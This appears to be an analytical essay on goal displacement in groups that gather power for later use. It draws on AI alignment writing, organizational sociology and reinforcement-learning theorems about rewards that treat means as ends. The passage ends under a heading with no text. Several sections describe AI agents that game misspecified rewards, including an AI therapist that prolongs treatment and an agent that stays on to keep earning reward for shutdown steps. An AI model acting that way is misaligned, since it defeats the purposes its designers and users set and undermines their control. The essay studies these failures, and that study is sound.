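# Goal Displacement: Whether Those Who Gather Power for Later Lose the Purpose It Was For

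## Gathering power now for a purpose settled later

Goal displacement happens when people begin to pursue a means as an end in itself, to the detriment of the end it was meant to serve. Suppose a trade union builds up a fund to make strikes possible, then starts to avoid strikes because they would drain the fund. Sociologists have written about this process since at least the 1930s, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have had their own version of the idea since 2001.

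Plans to gather money, allies and positions now and use them later are more prone to goal displacement than most. A group may adopt such a plan because it doesn't yet know what it wants in the long run, or because it knows but has rivals who will crowd it out if it spends too early. Either way, it has a deferred purpose, one it will serve, or perhaps even specify, only later.

The pressure from rivals to keep gathering power is easy to underrate. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on competition between humans and AI systems, describes two investors who start with $50 each. One triples the money every year and the other doubles it. After ten years, the faster investor holds about 98% of the total. If influence over the future grows in a similar way, a group that stops building influence in order to use it may soon have too little left to be useful.

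People disagree about whether anyone can carry out such a plan without losing themselves in it. *Does power corrupt?*, an essay about the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), reports that members feel very differently about gathering power now to use for good later. The author has a vague sense that people lose their way somewhere on the path to power, but is torn about how much to trust that sense.

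### The strategy-stealing assumption

The most explicit version of the plan comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, had argued that the humans can expect to end up with 99% of the universe. She divided them into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much as the AI, and the humans together keep their 99%.

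The argument relies on Christiano's premise that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to shape the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous one that wins similar flexible influence. "Stealing" a strategy means copying it. For example, an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips might begin by making a lot of money, and an AI working for humans can make money in the same way and deposit it in a different bank account.

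Christiano calls this influence "flexible" because humans can decide later how to use it. He wants it in that form because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. The paperclip maximizer knew from the start what its money was for, whereas the humans copy its strategy of gathering resources before they have settled on a purpose.

He thinks the assumption is close enough to true to reason with, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important, in his view, is that people may learn to build smart AI without learning to build aligned AI, so they can't use AI to gather anything for themselves. Others include threats to destroy the world unless the majority gives way, and the vulnerability of human bodies to an engineered plague. The list doesn't include people losing their purpose because they spent so long gathering the means to achieve it.

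Three of the ways strategy-stealing can fail resemble goal displacement. The first is value drift over generations: a sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no good way to make them last. Christiano calls this the most obvious way strategy-stealing has failed historically, but it worries him perhaps ten times less than other kinds of drift, partly because he suspects later generations may be more right than earlier ones. Succession causes this drift, so it would also happen to a noble who had gathered no power.

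Institutions with their own agendas come closer. If some values are easier to build an effective institution around, those values have an advantage, and Christiano can imagine a society that ends up optimizing something like a generalized short-term metric. This doesn't worry him much, because he thinks institutions are weak at defending themselves against the humans inside them. A company with 10,000 people spends most of its influence on wages and dividends, and so on what people want. The third near miss is persuasion. It may be easier to convert people to a simple ideology than to complicated values, so a group could keep its influence but have its values changed by someone else.

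Christiano's eleventh failure is the opposite problem: people may spend most of their resources early because they care about many things besides the distant future. If an AI with 1% of all resources puts everything into influencing the future and humans put in a tenth of theirs, the AI gets nearly 10% of the influence.

The gap in the list matters because strategy-stealing is a claim about how much influence a group has. A group that had come to love influence for its own sake could keep its full 99% forever and never use it. Goal displacement can therefore ruin the plan even if the assumption is true. Wei Dai, a commenter under Christiano's post, came close to this point when he separated the narrow claim that humans can capture similar influence from the stronger claim that capturing it would lead to an acceptable outcome, which is the claim that goal displacement threatens. He complained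 that people, himself included, switch between the two claims.

People who gather power before settling its purpose have no specific purpose to lose. They can still lose the fairly modest but essential willingness to stop at some point, work out what the influence is for, and use it accordingly.

### When a means becomes an end

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants for what it brings, and a terminal goal is something it wants for its own sake. Many things are both, such as work that people enjoy and also do for the pay.

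The sociologist Robert Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, gave goal displacement its usual wording: "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". His example was the official for whom obeying the rules has become the point of the job. Merton thought the process familiar and cited the political scientist Harold Lasswell's remark that human beings are distinguished by their infinite capacity for making ends of their means. His earlier essay *Social Structure and Anomie* applies the same idea to whole groups, in which activities that began as means become ends in themselves.

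Merton also pointed to the psychologist Gordon Allport, whose thesis of functional autonomy holds that a motive can outlive the need it first served and drive behaviour on its own. Merton regarded this account as complementary to his, since Allport explained the process within a person and he explained the pressures from the social structure that encourage it.

Unlike Merton's wording, the definition at the top requires that the original end suffer. A treasurer who comes to value the strike fund for its own sake, but still pays out when a strike comes, has acquired a new terminal goal without displacing the old one. Merton treats the harm as a further stage, when concern with the rules starts to interfere with the organization's purpose.

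Lost purpose is harder to notice in the pursuit of power than in the application of rules. A rule that has lost its purpose eventually produces an absurd decision, and somebody notices. Power is useful for nearly any purpose, so a group that gathers it for no purpose can look sensible for a long time. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length early work on AI safety, calls power "personal" when its holder can use it for any end. He says Rockefeller had this kind of power, whereas the power of Gandhi and Martin Luther King depended on what they were using it for. He claims that humans have an evolved tendency to prefer personal power, and to accumulate it even at the expense of the altruistic goal they profess. The claim rests on an argument from evolution, not on measurements. If it is right, personal power is the kind people should least trust themselves to gather.

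(Yudkowsky had once held such a plan himself. As a boy he pictured getting rich first and then funding the things he wanted. He still thought this perfectly valid, provided that it works and that one follows up on it.)

His term for the machine version is "subgoal stomp", in which an instrumental goal (the "subgoal") displaces a terminal one (the "supergoal"). For example, an AI asked to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, turns the whole solar system into computers to do it, killing the person who wanted the proof. The wiki of the forum LessWrong later equated the term with goal displacement and described two ways it can happen. Either the agent's goals shift so that a subgoal becomes a supergoal, or the designer specifies a means as the end from the start.

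In Yudkowsky's original account, the first route is short foresight, where the AI doesn't look far enough ahead to notice what its plan does to people. Its goals haven't changed, so this is a planning mistake rather than displacement in Merton's sense. He discussed something closer to shifting goals under the heading of habituation, in which shortcuts that serve a subgoal accumulate until they operate without it. He expected an AI to see this as a fault and guard against it, for instance by recording why it adopted each shortcut so that it could drop the shortcut when the reason no longer applied. But he made an exception for habits that creep into decisions about the goal system itself, which he thought could be catastrophic.

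The designer's route is the same in both versions. The purpose is lost at the handover, without any agent's goals needing to shift. In LessWrong's human example, a manager pays a bonus for finding and fixing bugs, and her engineers, doing just what she asked, arrange to produce many bugs that are easy to find and fix. A founder who cares about some distant good but rewards the staff for growth has set up the same problem.

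Telling an AI simply to acquire influence would risk a subgoal stomp, in which a subgoal overrides the goal it was meant to serve. In the comments under his post, Christiano describes a preference more like making him money and then making sure that he remains in control of the company and its profits. Without the second part, that instruction would carry the same risk.

### Four things that look like goal displacement

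A group that saves prudently is following its plan. It still wants to achieve its goal, but the time hasn't come, so it keeps gathering power. Christiano suggests, for example, that people could pool resources for a future lottery over who gets to use them, and become wiser in the meantime. To outsiders, this might look like decades of hoarding.

Goal succession is the open adoption of a new goal after the old one has been achieved or given up. For example, when a disease disappears, the members of a society founded to fight it may vote to fight another. Sometimes they mainly want to keep the society going, but even then a new goal has replaced the old one, and the society's means serve it.

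A considered change of mind is the hardest case to distinguish from goal displacement, since allowing for one is a large part of why people put off settling a purpose. A group has learned something if it found reasons that bear on what is worth wanting and that its earlier self might have accepted. If every new reason favours holding more influence for longer, suspicion is fair. *Don't go bankrupt, don't go rogue*, an essay on personal ambition, plots power against drift from one's current goals. A person might gain a little power and keep nearly all of it for those goals, or perhaps double it and find that the goals have moved a long way. Judged by the current goals, doubling is worthwhile only if more than half of the new total still serves them. The author allows that the new goals might be better, which this calculation cannot show.

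Sometimes the stated purpose was never sincere. *Does power corrupt?* treats Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as an example of someone already corrupt gaining power, rather than of power corrupting someone, on the ground that his billions changed him very little. A group should keep watch on those who hold power if power changes people, but should choose more carefully who gets it if power attracts the wrong people.

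An organization can lose its purpose over twenty years even if no member ever changes their mind. This can happen if people who enjoy gathering power rise faster than people who keep asking what it's for.

### Telling a saver from a hoarder

The main difficulty with the evidence is that someone sincerely saving power for a later purpose and someone accumulating it for its own sake behave alike until the time comes to use it. Both gather power and turn down chances to use it. Asked when they will start, both answer "not yet", for reasons that may be good. Rivals make the two harder to tell apart, because as long as a rival is growing quickly there is an argument for waiting another year, and the hoarder can make it as honestly as the saver. Sincerity in conversation is little help, because a person whose goals have shifted may not know it.

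A devaluation test would separate a saver from a hoarder by removing or satisfying the purpose and checking whether the behaviour that served it continues. Psychologists do this with rats by making a food worthless to the animal and then checking whether it still presses the lever that used to deliver it. A saver whose purpose is gone should stop, or at least want a new reason to continue, while a hoarder should carry on much as before. Yudkowsky applied the test in a thought experiment about an AI with a goal that, once fulfilled, can never become unfulfilled. He thought the AI might fall quiet, act at random, or lock on to some subgoal still marked as valid because it was never updated when the main goal was finished.

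The test is hard to run outside a laboratory. Money and influence serve many purposes, so removing one may leave many legitimate reasons to keep gathering them. An unspecified purpose makes the test harder still, because no event can remove it. Behaviour that persists may also be either a habit, which a group might drop once someone pointed it out, or a new terminal goal, which the group would defend.

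A more practical variant for deferred purposes is to have the group write down in advance the conditions under which it will start to spend, and then see what it does when they arrive. If it spends, we have decent evidence of sincerity. If it decides the conditions need revising, we learn less, because a thoughtful saver might decide the same thing, though a third and fourth revision would tell us more.

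### What "reliably" would require

Some groups almost certainly lose their purpose while gathering power, but this alone wouldn't count for much against the plan. The stronger claim, that putting off the purpose reliably leads to losing it, depends on how often this happens.

An estimate of how often groups lose their purpose while gathering power must include every group that set out to gather first and spend later, even the unremarkable ones that spent the money as promised and closed. Counting only well-known cases would overstate the rate, because movements that grew rich and forgot their purpose are easy to name.

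How quickly groups lose their purpose matters as much, because some plan to wait much longer than others. If, for illustration, each group had a 1% chance each year of losing its purpose for good, about 90% would still have it after ten years and about 37% after a century. A foundation that plans to spend its money within a decade could accept that risk, but it would probably be too high for people who hope to settle the long-run future.

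The result changes if groups can recover their purpose. Suppose also that each year, a group that has lost its purpose has a 4% chance of recovering it, perhaps through a lawsuit or a revolt of the members. In the long run, about 80% of groups would then be pursuing their purpose at any given time. So it matters a great deal whether anyone with the power to correct the group still remembers what it was meant to do.

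Finally, the evidence has to include a comparison with groups that did not defer. They lose their purposes too, because founders die and fashions change. An old endowment that has drifted from its founder's aims counts against deferral only if charities of the same age that spent their money as it came in, such as soup kitchens, have stayed closer to theirs.

"Reliably", then, should mean that most groups that defer a purpose lose it within the time they meant to wait and seldom recover it. It should also mean that they lose it clearly more often than similar groups that used their power as they gained it. Weaker findings could still help a group decide whether to wait, since it needs at least a rough estimate of the added risk to weigh against what it would lose to faster-growing rivals by using its power now.

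## Sociological theories of why organizations come to serve their own growth

Sociologists had reasons to expect organizations to lose their purpose long before anyone tried to count how often it happens. Some of their theories describe groups that grow for the sake of growing. Others describe officials who focus on following a rule and lose sight of its purpose, or agencies that owe too many favours, though people often cite these theories as if they were about growth too. Some of the theories give a group that plans to gather power and wait more reason to worry than others do.

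### When the staff live off the organization

The best-known theory comes from Robert Michels's *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his 1911 book *Political Parties*. Michels starts by arguing that a large party has to delegate, because ten thousand members can't meet regularly to run their own affairs, and if they did, no speaker could make himself heard.

Some early workers' organizations tried to limit their leaders' power. Early leagues of Italian farm workers required a chief to win four-fifths of the votes, and he couldn't open wage talks without written authority signed by every member. Some early English unions chose delegates in rotation or by lot. But the work gets harder as an organization grows, and a member picked by lot probably can't draft a law or negotiate with an employer, so the organization begins to train and pay specialists. The German Social Democratic Party (SPD),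 Michels's main example, ran a school for this in Berlin from 1906. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement and 49 found posts in it as soon as the course ended. The remaining 40 went back to manual work, and Michels says that people in their position tended to resent the party for it.

Officials have more to lose when the organization is their livelihood. In the SPD's early days, its local agents kept their ordinary trades and got a modest grant at most, whereas a full-time official had no trade to go back to. *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, a chapter by Tolbert and Hiatt that extends Michels's argument to business corporations, quotes his remark that for such people the loss of their positions "would be a financial disaster". The chapter adds that officials whose fortunes depend on the organization's survival grow reluctant to do anything that might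 lead the state to punish it or break it up. That reluctance rules out much of what a revolutionary party exists to do. The danger was real, since many of the SPD's leaders had lived through laws against socialists.

Miński (2017), in *Robert Michels jako prekursor socjologii organizacji*, reports that organization theorists in the United States credit Michels with discovering goal displacement, and summarizes his account of it. In that account, the socialists' goal was democracy, and organization was their means of reaching it. They spent half a century building a model organization, and they could excuse the concentration of power at the top as a temporary tactic for beating rival parties. Michels concluded that preserving the organization had become a goal in itself.

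His strongest evidence is an argument he attributes to the party's radicals. They held that, since organization was the only way to reach socialism, the party's revolutionary content lay in its organization, and the party should abandon democracy if it got in the organization's way. They still believed in the revolution, but had concluded that because the organization was useful, nobody should put it at risk.

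Michels thought members would seldom dismiss leaders who had strayed from the organization's purpose, because members had come to depend on the leaders' knowledge of procedure and politics. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned their seats after a disagreement with the members over a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them. Tolbert and Hiatt add that this knowledge builds up with time in office, so leaders become harder to replace the longer they stay. A group that plans to wait for decades should therefore worry about how hard its leaders will be to replace.

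Michels summed up his theory, now known as the iron law of oligarchy, as "Who says organization, says oligarchy". The law is about who rules an organization, while goal displacement is about what they rule it for. Either can occur without the other, since a small committee could run a fund for fifty years without consulting anybody and then spend it as the founders wished, while a democratic club could vote every year to keep its money in the bank. Michels argues that oligarchy leads to goal displacement mainly because officials depend on the organization for their livelihoods. Evidence that a few people end up in charge of most organizations would therefore not prove the more important half of his argument, that those few lose the original purpose.

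The chain also ends in preservation, which isn't always the same as growth. An official who fears the police may prefer a small party that doesn't alarm them. Growth becomes the aim if size brings safety or better salaries, or if rivals are growing too.

Michels based much of this argument on what he saw as a member of the SPD between 1902 and 1907, and he left the party disenchanted. He chose to study socialist parties because they were committed to democracy, so if oligarchy took hold there, it could presumably take hold anywhere. Cases chosen this way can show that oligarchy is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often it occurs. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) still grants that large parties, at least, tend to fall under the control of their professional staff, and that workers who become full-time politicians typically stop being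 working class.

### When obedience outlives its reason

Merton argued in his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* that a bureaucracy works only if its officials behave predictably, which takes discipline, and that discipline lasts only if they feel strongly about doing their duty. The organization therefore instils this feeling, and makes it stronger than the work requires as a margin of safety, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than its expected load. The feeling then shifts from the organization's aims to the details of its rules, so officials apply a rule even in cases that nobody imagined when it was written.

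Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence in the United States. He spent the expedition on an American ship and at an American base, on land the United States had a claim to, but the naturalization bureau wouldn't assume that the base was on American soil.

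Careers reinforce the habit, because officials who rise by seniority towards a pension have good reason to be careful. But Merton thought self-interest was too simple an explanation for their resistance to change, and suggested that pride in the craft may matter more. He notes that even pickpockets delight in mastering the theft from a left front trouser pocket, despite the risk. Paying officials differently might solve the problem Michels described, but if Merton is right, it would do little to reduce this resistance.

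Merton's essay doesn't claim that organizations come to pursue their own growth, though writers often cite him for this because he gave goal displacement its usual wording. The officials he describes apply rules and don't accumulate anything, and nothing in his argument explains why a treasurer would want a larger treasury. They also have secure posts and face little competition for promotion, so they are under little pressure to outgrow a rival. He comes closest to discussing power when he describes officials who start to treat their authority and privileges as morally theirs, although these began as technical conveniences. This might explain why people hold on to power they already have, but not why they gather more.

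His reasoning does apply in one respect to groups that save power for later, though he didn't make this argument himself. Such a group must teach its members to turn down good uses for its power now. Because the temptation to spend it is constant, the group will probably teach restraint more forcefully than it needs to. Members may then come to treat "not yet" the way the naturalization bureau treated its continuous residence rule.

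In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, the French sociologist Michel Crozier criticizes Merton for not discussing two questions. Crozier asks why people stick to rigid rules if the rules serve an organization so badly, and why the organization doesn't keep getting worse if every failure leads to more control, and more control to further failure. Merton's essay therefore gives little idea of how much of an organization's purpose will survive, even where his mechanism is at work.

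### When daily business and allies set the direction

Philip Selznick's *An Approach to a Theory of Bureaucracy* (1943) starts from the fact that running an organization is work in itself, and doesn't assume that officials are frightened or devoted. Somebody has to meet the payroll and settle quarrels between departments, and these problems may have nothing to do with the organization's purpose. They take up a growing share of people's time and thought. Eventually they replace the purpose in people's daily work, although everybody may still sincerely believe in it.

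This is milder than the condition Michels described, because people who have only been busy might return to the purpose once someone points out how little time they give it. Those whose salaries are at stake may argue back.

Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) studies the deals an organization makes with outsiders. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was a federal agency founded in 1933 to dam the river, produce electricity and develop a poor region. It had powerful opponents and needed local support, so it left much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges. These had close ties to the Farm Bureau, which mostly represented better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, which means giving outsiders who might threaten an organization a share in its decisions.

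The deal brought the TVA the local support it wanted, but its new partners had aims of their own. Over time the agency sided with them against other federal farm programmes and retreated from its policy of keeping a broad strip of land around its reservoirs in public ownership. Both changes followed from commitments that each made sense when the agency made them, though the TVA had been founded to do neither.

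Crozier points out that Selznick went beyond Michels by taking the pressures of bureaucracy for granted and asking how people keep them partly under control. The ways he found included giving outsiders a share in decisions and spreading a common ideology among the staff. Sharing decisions with outsiders therefore helped keep the TVA working even though it distorted the agency's aims, which makes it hard to advise an organization simply to avoid the practice.

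Of all these accounts, Selznick's study of the TVA bears most directly on the gathering of influence, because it describes how an organization can gain allies while losing the freedom to decide how to use their support. Christiano's plan depends on winning influence that people can put to any use later. Money with no conditions attached fits that description, but the support of an ally who expects something in return may not. A coalition could therefore match its rivals' influence but have promised most of it away by the time it wanted to use it.

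### When nobody can see success

*Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals* (Warner and Havens, 1968) connects displacement with goals whose achievement people can't observe. Failure to achieve such goals should attract fewer complaints because it is harder to see. A blood bank can count the blood it collects, but a society for the moral improvement of the nation has no comparable measure. It still has to write an annual report and decide whom to promote, so it is likely to use numbers it does have, such as members and funds. Staff who raise those numbers then look successful, and the organization puts more effort into activities that raise them.

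Everyone involved can be honest. The board may know that membership isn't the same as moral improvement and may use the membership figure only because it has no better measure. But vagueness also helps Michels's anxious official, who can protect his job more easily when nobody can show that the organization is doing badly.

One could also test the account by checking whether organizations with observable goals drift less than organizations of similar age and size whose goals are vague. The argument gives a reason to expect this difference but no estimate of its size.

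### What changes when the purpose is deferred

A coalition that gathers now and spends later usually needs some permanent staff, if only to invest the money and keep the allies together. Unlike a nurse at a charitable hospital, who keeps her job by serving the hospital's purpose, a fundraiser for such a coalition may lose her job once the gathering is finished. The start of spending therefore threatens these staff in roughly the way that revolution threatened the SPD's officials.

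A deferred purpose also makes delay easier to defend. The SPD's members had a programme they could cite against their leaders, though on Michels's account it did them little good. Members of a coalition that hasn't settled its purpose have only an agreement to settle it one day, and it's hard to accuse anyone of breaking that agreement in any given year. Socialists excused centralized power as a temporary tactic for beating rivals, and that tactic is in effect the official plan of a group that defers its purpose.

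The same vagueness weakens the coalition when it bargains. An organization with a definite purpose can refuse an ally whose demands conflict with that purpose, but people who haven't yet decided what they want will find few clear conflicts. They therefore have less reason to refuse, and they may concede a lot before they learn what they have given up.

The problem that Warner and Havens describe takes a different form in a coalition that is gathering power for later use. Funds are a poor measure of an ordinary charity's success, but they are a good measure of how the coalition's plan is going while it is still gathering, so it has good reason to count them. The problem arises when the gathering is meant to stop, because by then the group has spent years measuring growth and has no practice in measuring anything else. Its leaders also probably rose to the top because they were good at growth.

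Some coalitions would escape parts of this. A dozen wealthy people who pool their savings and keep their day jobs don't depend on the pool for a living, so the crucial step in Michels's argument doesn't apply to them. The same is true of a pact between existing organizations that hires nobody. Such groups are also small enough to meet in one room, and may never need to delegate. Rivals give a coalition a reason to keep growing, but they also punish the timidity that Michels expected from officials, because a group that avoids every risk will fall behind.

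A vague purpose can also have benefits. Miński cites the political scientist Juan Linz, who found that later studies broadly supported Michels but that parties seemed less oligarchic than unions, interest groups and cooperatives. Linz suggested that this might be partly because parties have more general aims and ideologies and more voluntary membership, and so produce more factions. A coalition that hasn't settled its purpose might likewise have many members arguing about what it is for, which would make it hard to run but would force its leaders to address the question occasionally.

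Organizations can also try to remove the conditions on purpose. Tolbert and Hiatt describe research on worker-owned collectives that refuse to delegate. Their members make every important decision by consensus, rotate jobs so that nobody becomes the only expert, and keep rewards nearly equal. One American printers' union that kept its internal democracy paid its officials little more than its members. Tolbert and Hiatt doubt that many organizations could do without delegation, though, and they quote the sociologist James Coleman's point that an organization that requires everyone's agreement can do nothing until it has it.

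A coalition that gathers money for a later purpose tends to keep accumulating it without further decisions, because the investments earn returns and the members keep up their contributions. Spending the money does require a decision, and if any member can veto it, a rule meant to protect everybody's purposes could leave the money untouched for good. The result would be much the same as if the members had come to value the money for its own sake.

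### Objections to the theories

Alvin Gouldner (1955), in *Metaphysical Pathos and the Theory of Bureaucracy*, accused sociologists such as Michels and Selznick of fatalism. By metaphysical pathos he meant the mood a theory creates in its readers, and he thought readers of these theories were mistaking their own gloom for evidence. In a passage that Crozier quotes with approval, he complains that these writers insist bureaucracy is inevitable when they could be telling people how to mitigate it. He also argued that oligarchy can keep defeating democracy only if people keep rebuilding democracy, so an iron law of oligarchy would require an iron law of democracy. Michels had closely studied the forces that pull organizations away from their members but had paid little attention to those that pull them back.

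That omission is serious if groups often recover a lost purpose. Michels did discuss revolts, but he thought that leaders always suppress the masses' occasional uprisings, and that a leader in real danger usually faces a rival leader who wants the post. Yet he also wrote that the question worth discussing was how far democracy is achievable at a given moment, which doesn't quite fit an iron law.

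Gouldner's point seems right to me against the word "iron" and weaker as comfort for a coalition that defers.

People who rebuild a democracy generally remember what it was for. If a coalition never specified its purpose, members who revolt against its leaders have no earlier statement of purpose to restore and can only demand that the group choose one.

In *Two Approaches to Organizational Analysis* (1960), Amitai Etzioni objected to the standard these studies use. They compare an organization's stated goal, which is an ideal, with what a real organization does. Real organizations have limited money and tired staff, so they nearly always fall short, and the researcher can report a failure before doing any research. In *Modern Organizations* (1964), Etzioni likened this to an engineer calling every light bulb ineffective because it turns only about 5% of its electricity into light. Comparing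 bulbs with each other is more useful.

The objection is strong against anyone who cites only the gap between the SPD's programme and its conduct. It is weaker against a claim about change, because a researcher can compare a party with its own past without mentioning an ideal. But founders tend to promise a great deal before they have hired anyone or paid any rent, so a comparison with the founding years may show some decline even if the party's conduct hasn't worsened. Comparing groups that defer their purpose with similar groups that don't would avoid this problem. Etzioni's warning applies especially to a coalition that is still gathering power, because by design it spends none of its resources on its final purpose.

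Etzioni also observed that an organization which put everything into its goal, and nothing into recruiting or maintenance, would soon be in trouble. Michels would have agreed, since he called organization "the weapon of the weak" and thought workers helpless without it. So concern for survival isn't goal displacement by itself, and a union that guards its strike fund has displaced its goal only if it refuses a strike that its members need and could win.

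An ordinary union faces such tests fairly often, and its members can watch what it does, but a coalition with a deferred purpose may go decades without one. Michels's officials could argue that the organization had to survive first only until someone asked about the revolution. For the coalition, this remains a good argument every year until the time comes to use its power, because nearly everything it could do for its purpose depends on its still existing.

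## Mathematical models of rewarding a means

Warner and Havens expected organizations that can't observe success to reward growth instead, but their argument doesn't show how much reward it takes to do harm. With mathematical models, researchers can calculate that amount exactly, though only for very small invented worlds. The most useful models come from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to get the highest numerical score it can.

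### Reward and value

Researchers in this field call the program an agent and its score the reward. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a square on a board, and chooses an action that may take it to another. Each state gives an immediate reward, which can be zero or negative. A state's value is the reward the agent can expect it to lead to. Holding a train ticket gives no pleasure, so its reward is zero, but it has a high value for someone who wants to see the sea.

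An agent can work hard to reach high-value states while wanting only reward. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) likens reward to the drives that evolution built into animals, and value to what an animal learns during its life about how to satisfy them. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) notes that a learned signal stops motivating an animal unless the real reward keeps following it. So if the trains stopped running, an agent that had learned the value of tickets would eventually stop collecting them, while an agent whose designer had attached a reward to tickets would continue.

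In these terms, a designer causes goal displacement by writing down a state's value as if it were its reward.

### A world with three states

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, asked how bad this mistake can get when the designer makes it only slightly. Their example has three states:

- The common state pays 0. An agent that tries to leave it succeeds with only a small probability, ε, at each step.
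- The means pays −1 a step. The agent can stay there as long as it likes, or move on to the end.
- The end pays a large reward, M, and then sends the agent back to the common state.

Suppose that M is 20 and ε is 1/100. An agent that always heads for the end spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps on average, or about 0.19 a step, and no other behavior earns more. The worst behavior is to go to the means and stay there, which earns −1 a step.

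Now suppose the designer mistakenly writes a reward of x at the means instead of −1. An agent that stays at the means collects x at every step, while an agent that keeps going for the end collects x + 20 every 102 steps. Staying is better if x is greater than (x + 20)/102, which simplifies to x greater than 20/101, or about 0.2. This threshold is about 1% of the reward at the end. Above it, an agent that maximizes the written reward stays at the means forever and receives a true reward of −1 per step.

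The 1% figure slightly understates the error. The designer has to turn a loss of 1 into a gain of 0.2, so the whole error is about 1.2, or 6% of the end's reward. That is still a small error to cause the worst possible outcome.

The change in behaviour is also sudden. At x = 0.19 the agent behaves perfectly, and at x = 0.21 it behaves as badly as it can. Someone who tested the agent only with the smaller reward would find nothing wrong with it.

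### Why the example is so fragile

The values in the worked case help explain the result. The table gives them relative to the common state, whose value is therefore zero.

| State | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 18.6 |
| End | 20 | 19.8 |

The means is worth almost as much as the end because an agent that has the means has already done the hard part, getting out of the common state. If the reward includes even a little of this value, the agent will therefore receive a large reward for staying where it is.

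Marklund and colleagues measure how far a designer confuses reward with value by the share of value in the mixture. A designer who makes no mistake uses 100% reward, and one who confuses the two completely uses 100% value. In the worked case, just over 6% value is enough to keep the agent at the means. If the reward for the end were 2,000 instead of 20, about 1% would be enough, because a larger reward for the end also raises the value of the means.

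Their Theorem 1 extends this result to any share of value, however small, within the three-state world. If M is large enough and ε small enough, an agent that is optimal for a mixture with at least that share of value earns a true reward of −1 per step. For a share of 10%, their proof covers every case where M is above 900 and ε is below 1/30, though the worked case goes wrong at much less extreme values.

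They identify two conditions that make a world fragile in this way: the agent can't visit the most rewarding states often, and there are states of high value but poor reward that it can visit often or stay in. Both conditions matter in the example. If the agent could always leave the common state at the first attempt, a round trip would take three steps, and the reward at the means would have to exceed 10, half the reward at the end, before staying became the better choice. If the agent had to move on from the means after one step, no positive reward there would do any harm.

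A plan to gather power now and use it later seems to meet both conditions. The group can hold money and influence for as long as it likes, and it may get to use them for their final purpose only once. In the three-state world, an end the agent can reach only once is the extreme case of an end it can rarely revisit. An agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future would then hold the means forever if holding them gave any positive reward.

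A deadline would change this. If the agent knew that everything stopped after 1,000 steps, and holding the means brought less reward than reaching the end, it would hold the means until the last moment and then go for the end, because it would have nothing left to gain by waiting. The agent would still pursue its purpose, though late and after incurring the true penalty for holding the means all that time.

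Marklund and colleagues say that Theorem 1 applies only to their example, and they leave a more general theorem to future work. They also expect that real mistakes will seldom be exact mixtures of reward and value. To suggest that the problem extends beyond their example, they cite agents in Atari games that got stuck at a subgoal, and they offer some imagined cases. In one, an AI therapist treats patients with obsessive compulsive disorder, who might wash their hands over and over. A human therapist would ask the patient to resist the urge for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. If the AI earns reward for each short success, it does best by repeating the one-minute exercise, since a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward.

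In another imagined case, designers want an agent to shut itself down. If they reward it for taking steps towards shutting down, it may stay on so that it can keep taking them. Similarly, if a foundation is meant to spend all its money and close, staff whose job is to prepare for the closure might delay it to keep doing that job.

As with the manager who paid her engineers for fixing bugs, the purpose in these examples is lost when one party passes a goal to another. The theorem is therefore strong evidence that a small mistake in doing so can ruin the result, at least in some worlds, but it isn't evidence that an agent with the right goal will drift away from it.

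### Learning the wrong reward from people's choices

Designers seldom write every reward by hand. They often show people two short clips of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and look for the reward function that best explains their answers. This assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with more reward.

People also care about where a clip leaves the agent. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may hate them and eat them for her health, and the assistant can't tell which from her choice alone. It should cook more vegetables if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she hates them.

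Theorem 2 shows that the program can learn the value function itself, up to a constant. This happens when each clip is a single move, both clips start in the same state, the comparisons link all the states together, the program has unlimited data, and people judge each clip by its reward plus the value of the state it ends in. Because the clips share a starting state, the reward there cancels out, and people's answers depend only on the value of the state each move leads to. The program then records that value as the state's reward.

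In the worked case, the agent would learn rewards of 0, 18.6 and 19.8. Staying at the means would then seem to yield 18.6 a step, compared with less than 0.4 for going for the end. By Theorem 3, an agent that learns this way always ends up stuck at the means if M is above a fairly low threshold. That threshold is about 1.01 when ε is 1/100, so the stakes don't need to be high.

Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the program learns a mixture of reward and value from them. Marklund and colleagues say that this still leads to severe misalignment, though they prove it only for single moves. They accept that future systems may separate means from ends better, but doubt that any will do it perfectly.

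New members of an organization face a similar problem when they try to infer its goals from what it praises. This is only an analogy, because people can ask what the goals are, though asking won't help much if the group hasn't settled them. While a group is still gathering power, nearly every choice its leaders make is between better and worse ways of gathering it. A newcomer who learns from those choices learns a lot about the value of money and allies but almost nothing about what they are for.

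### Paying for a means and taking the payment back

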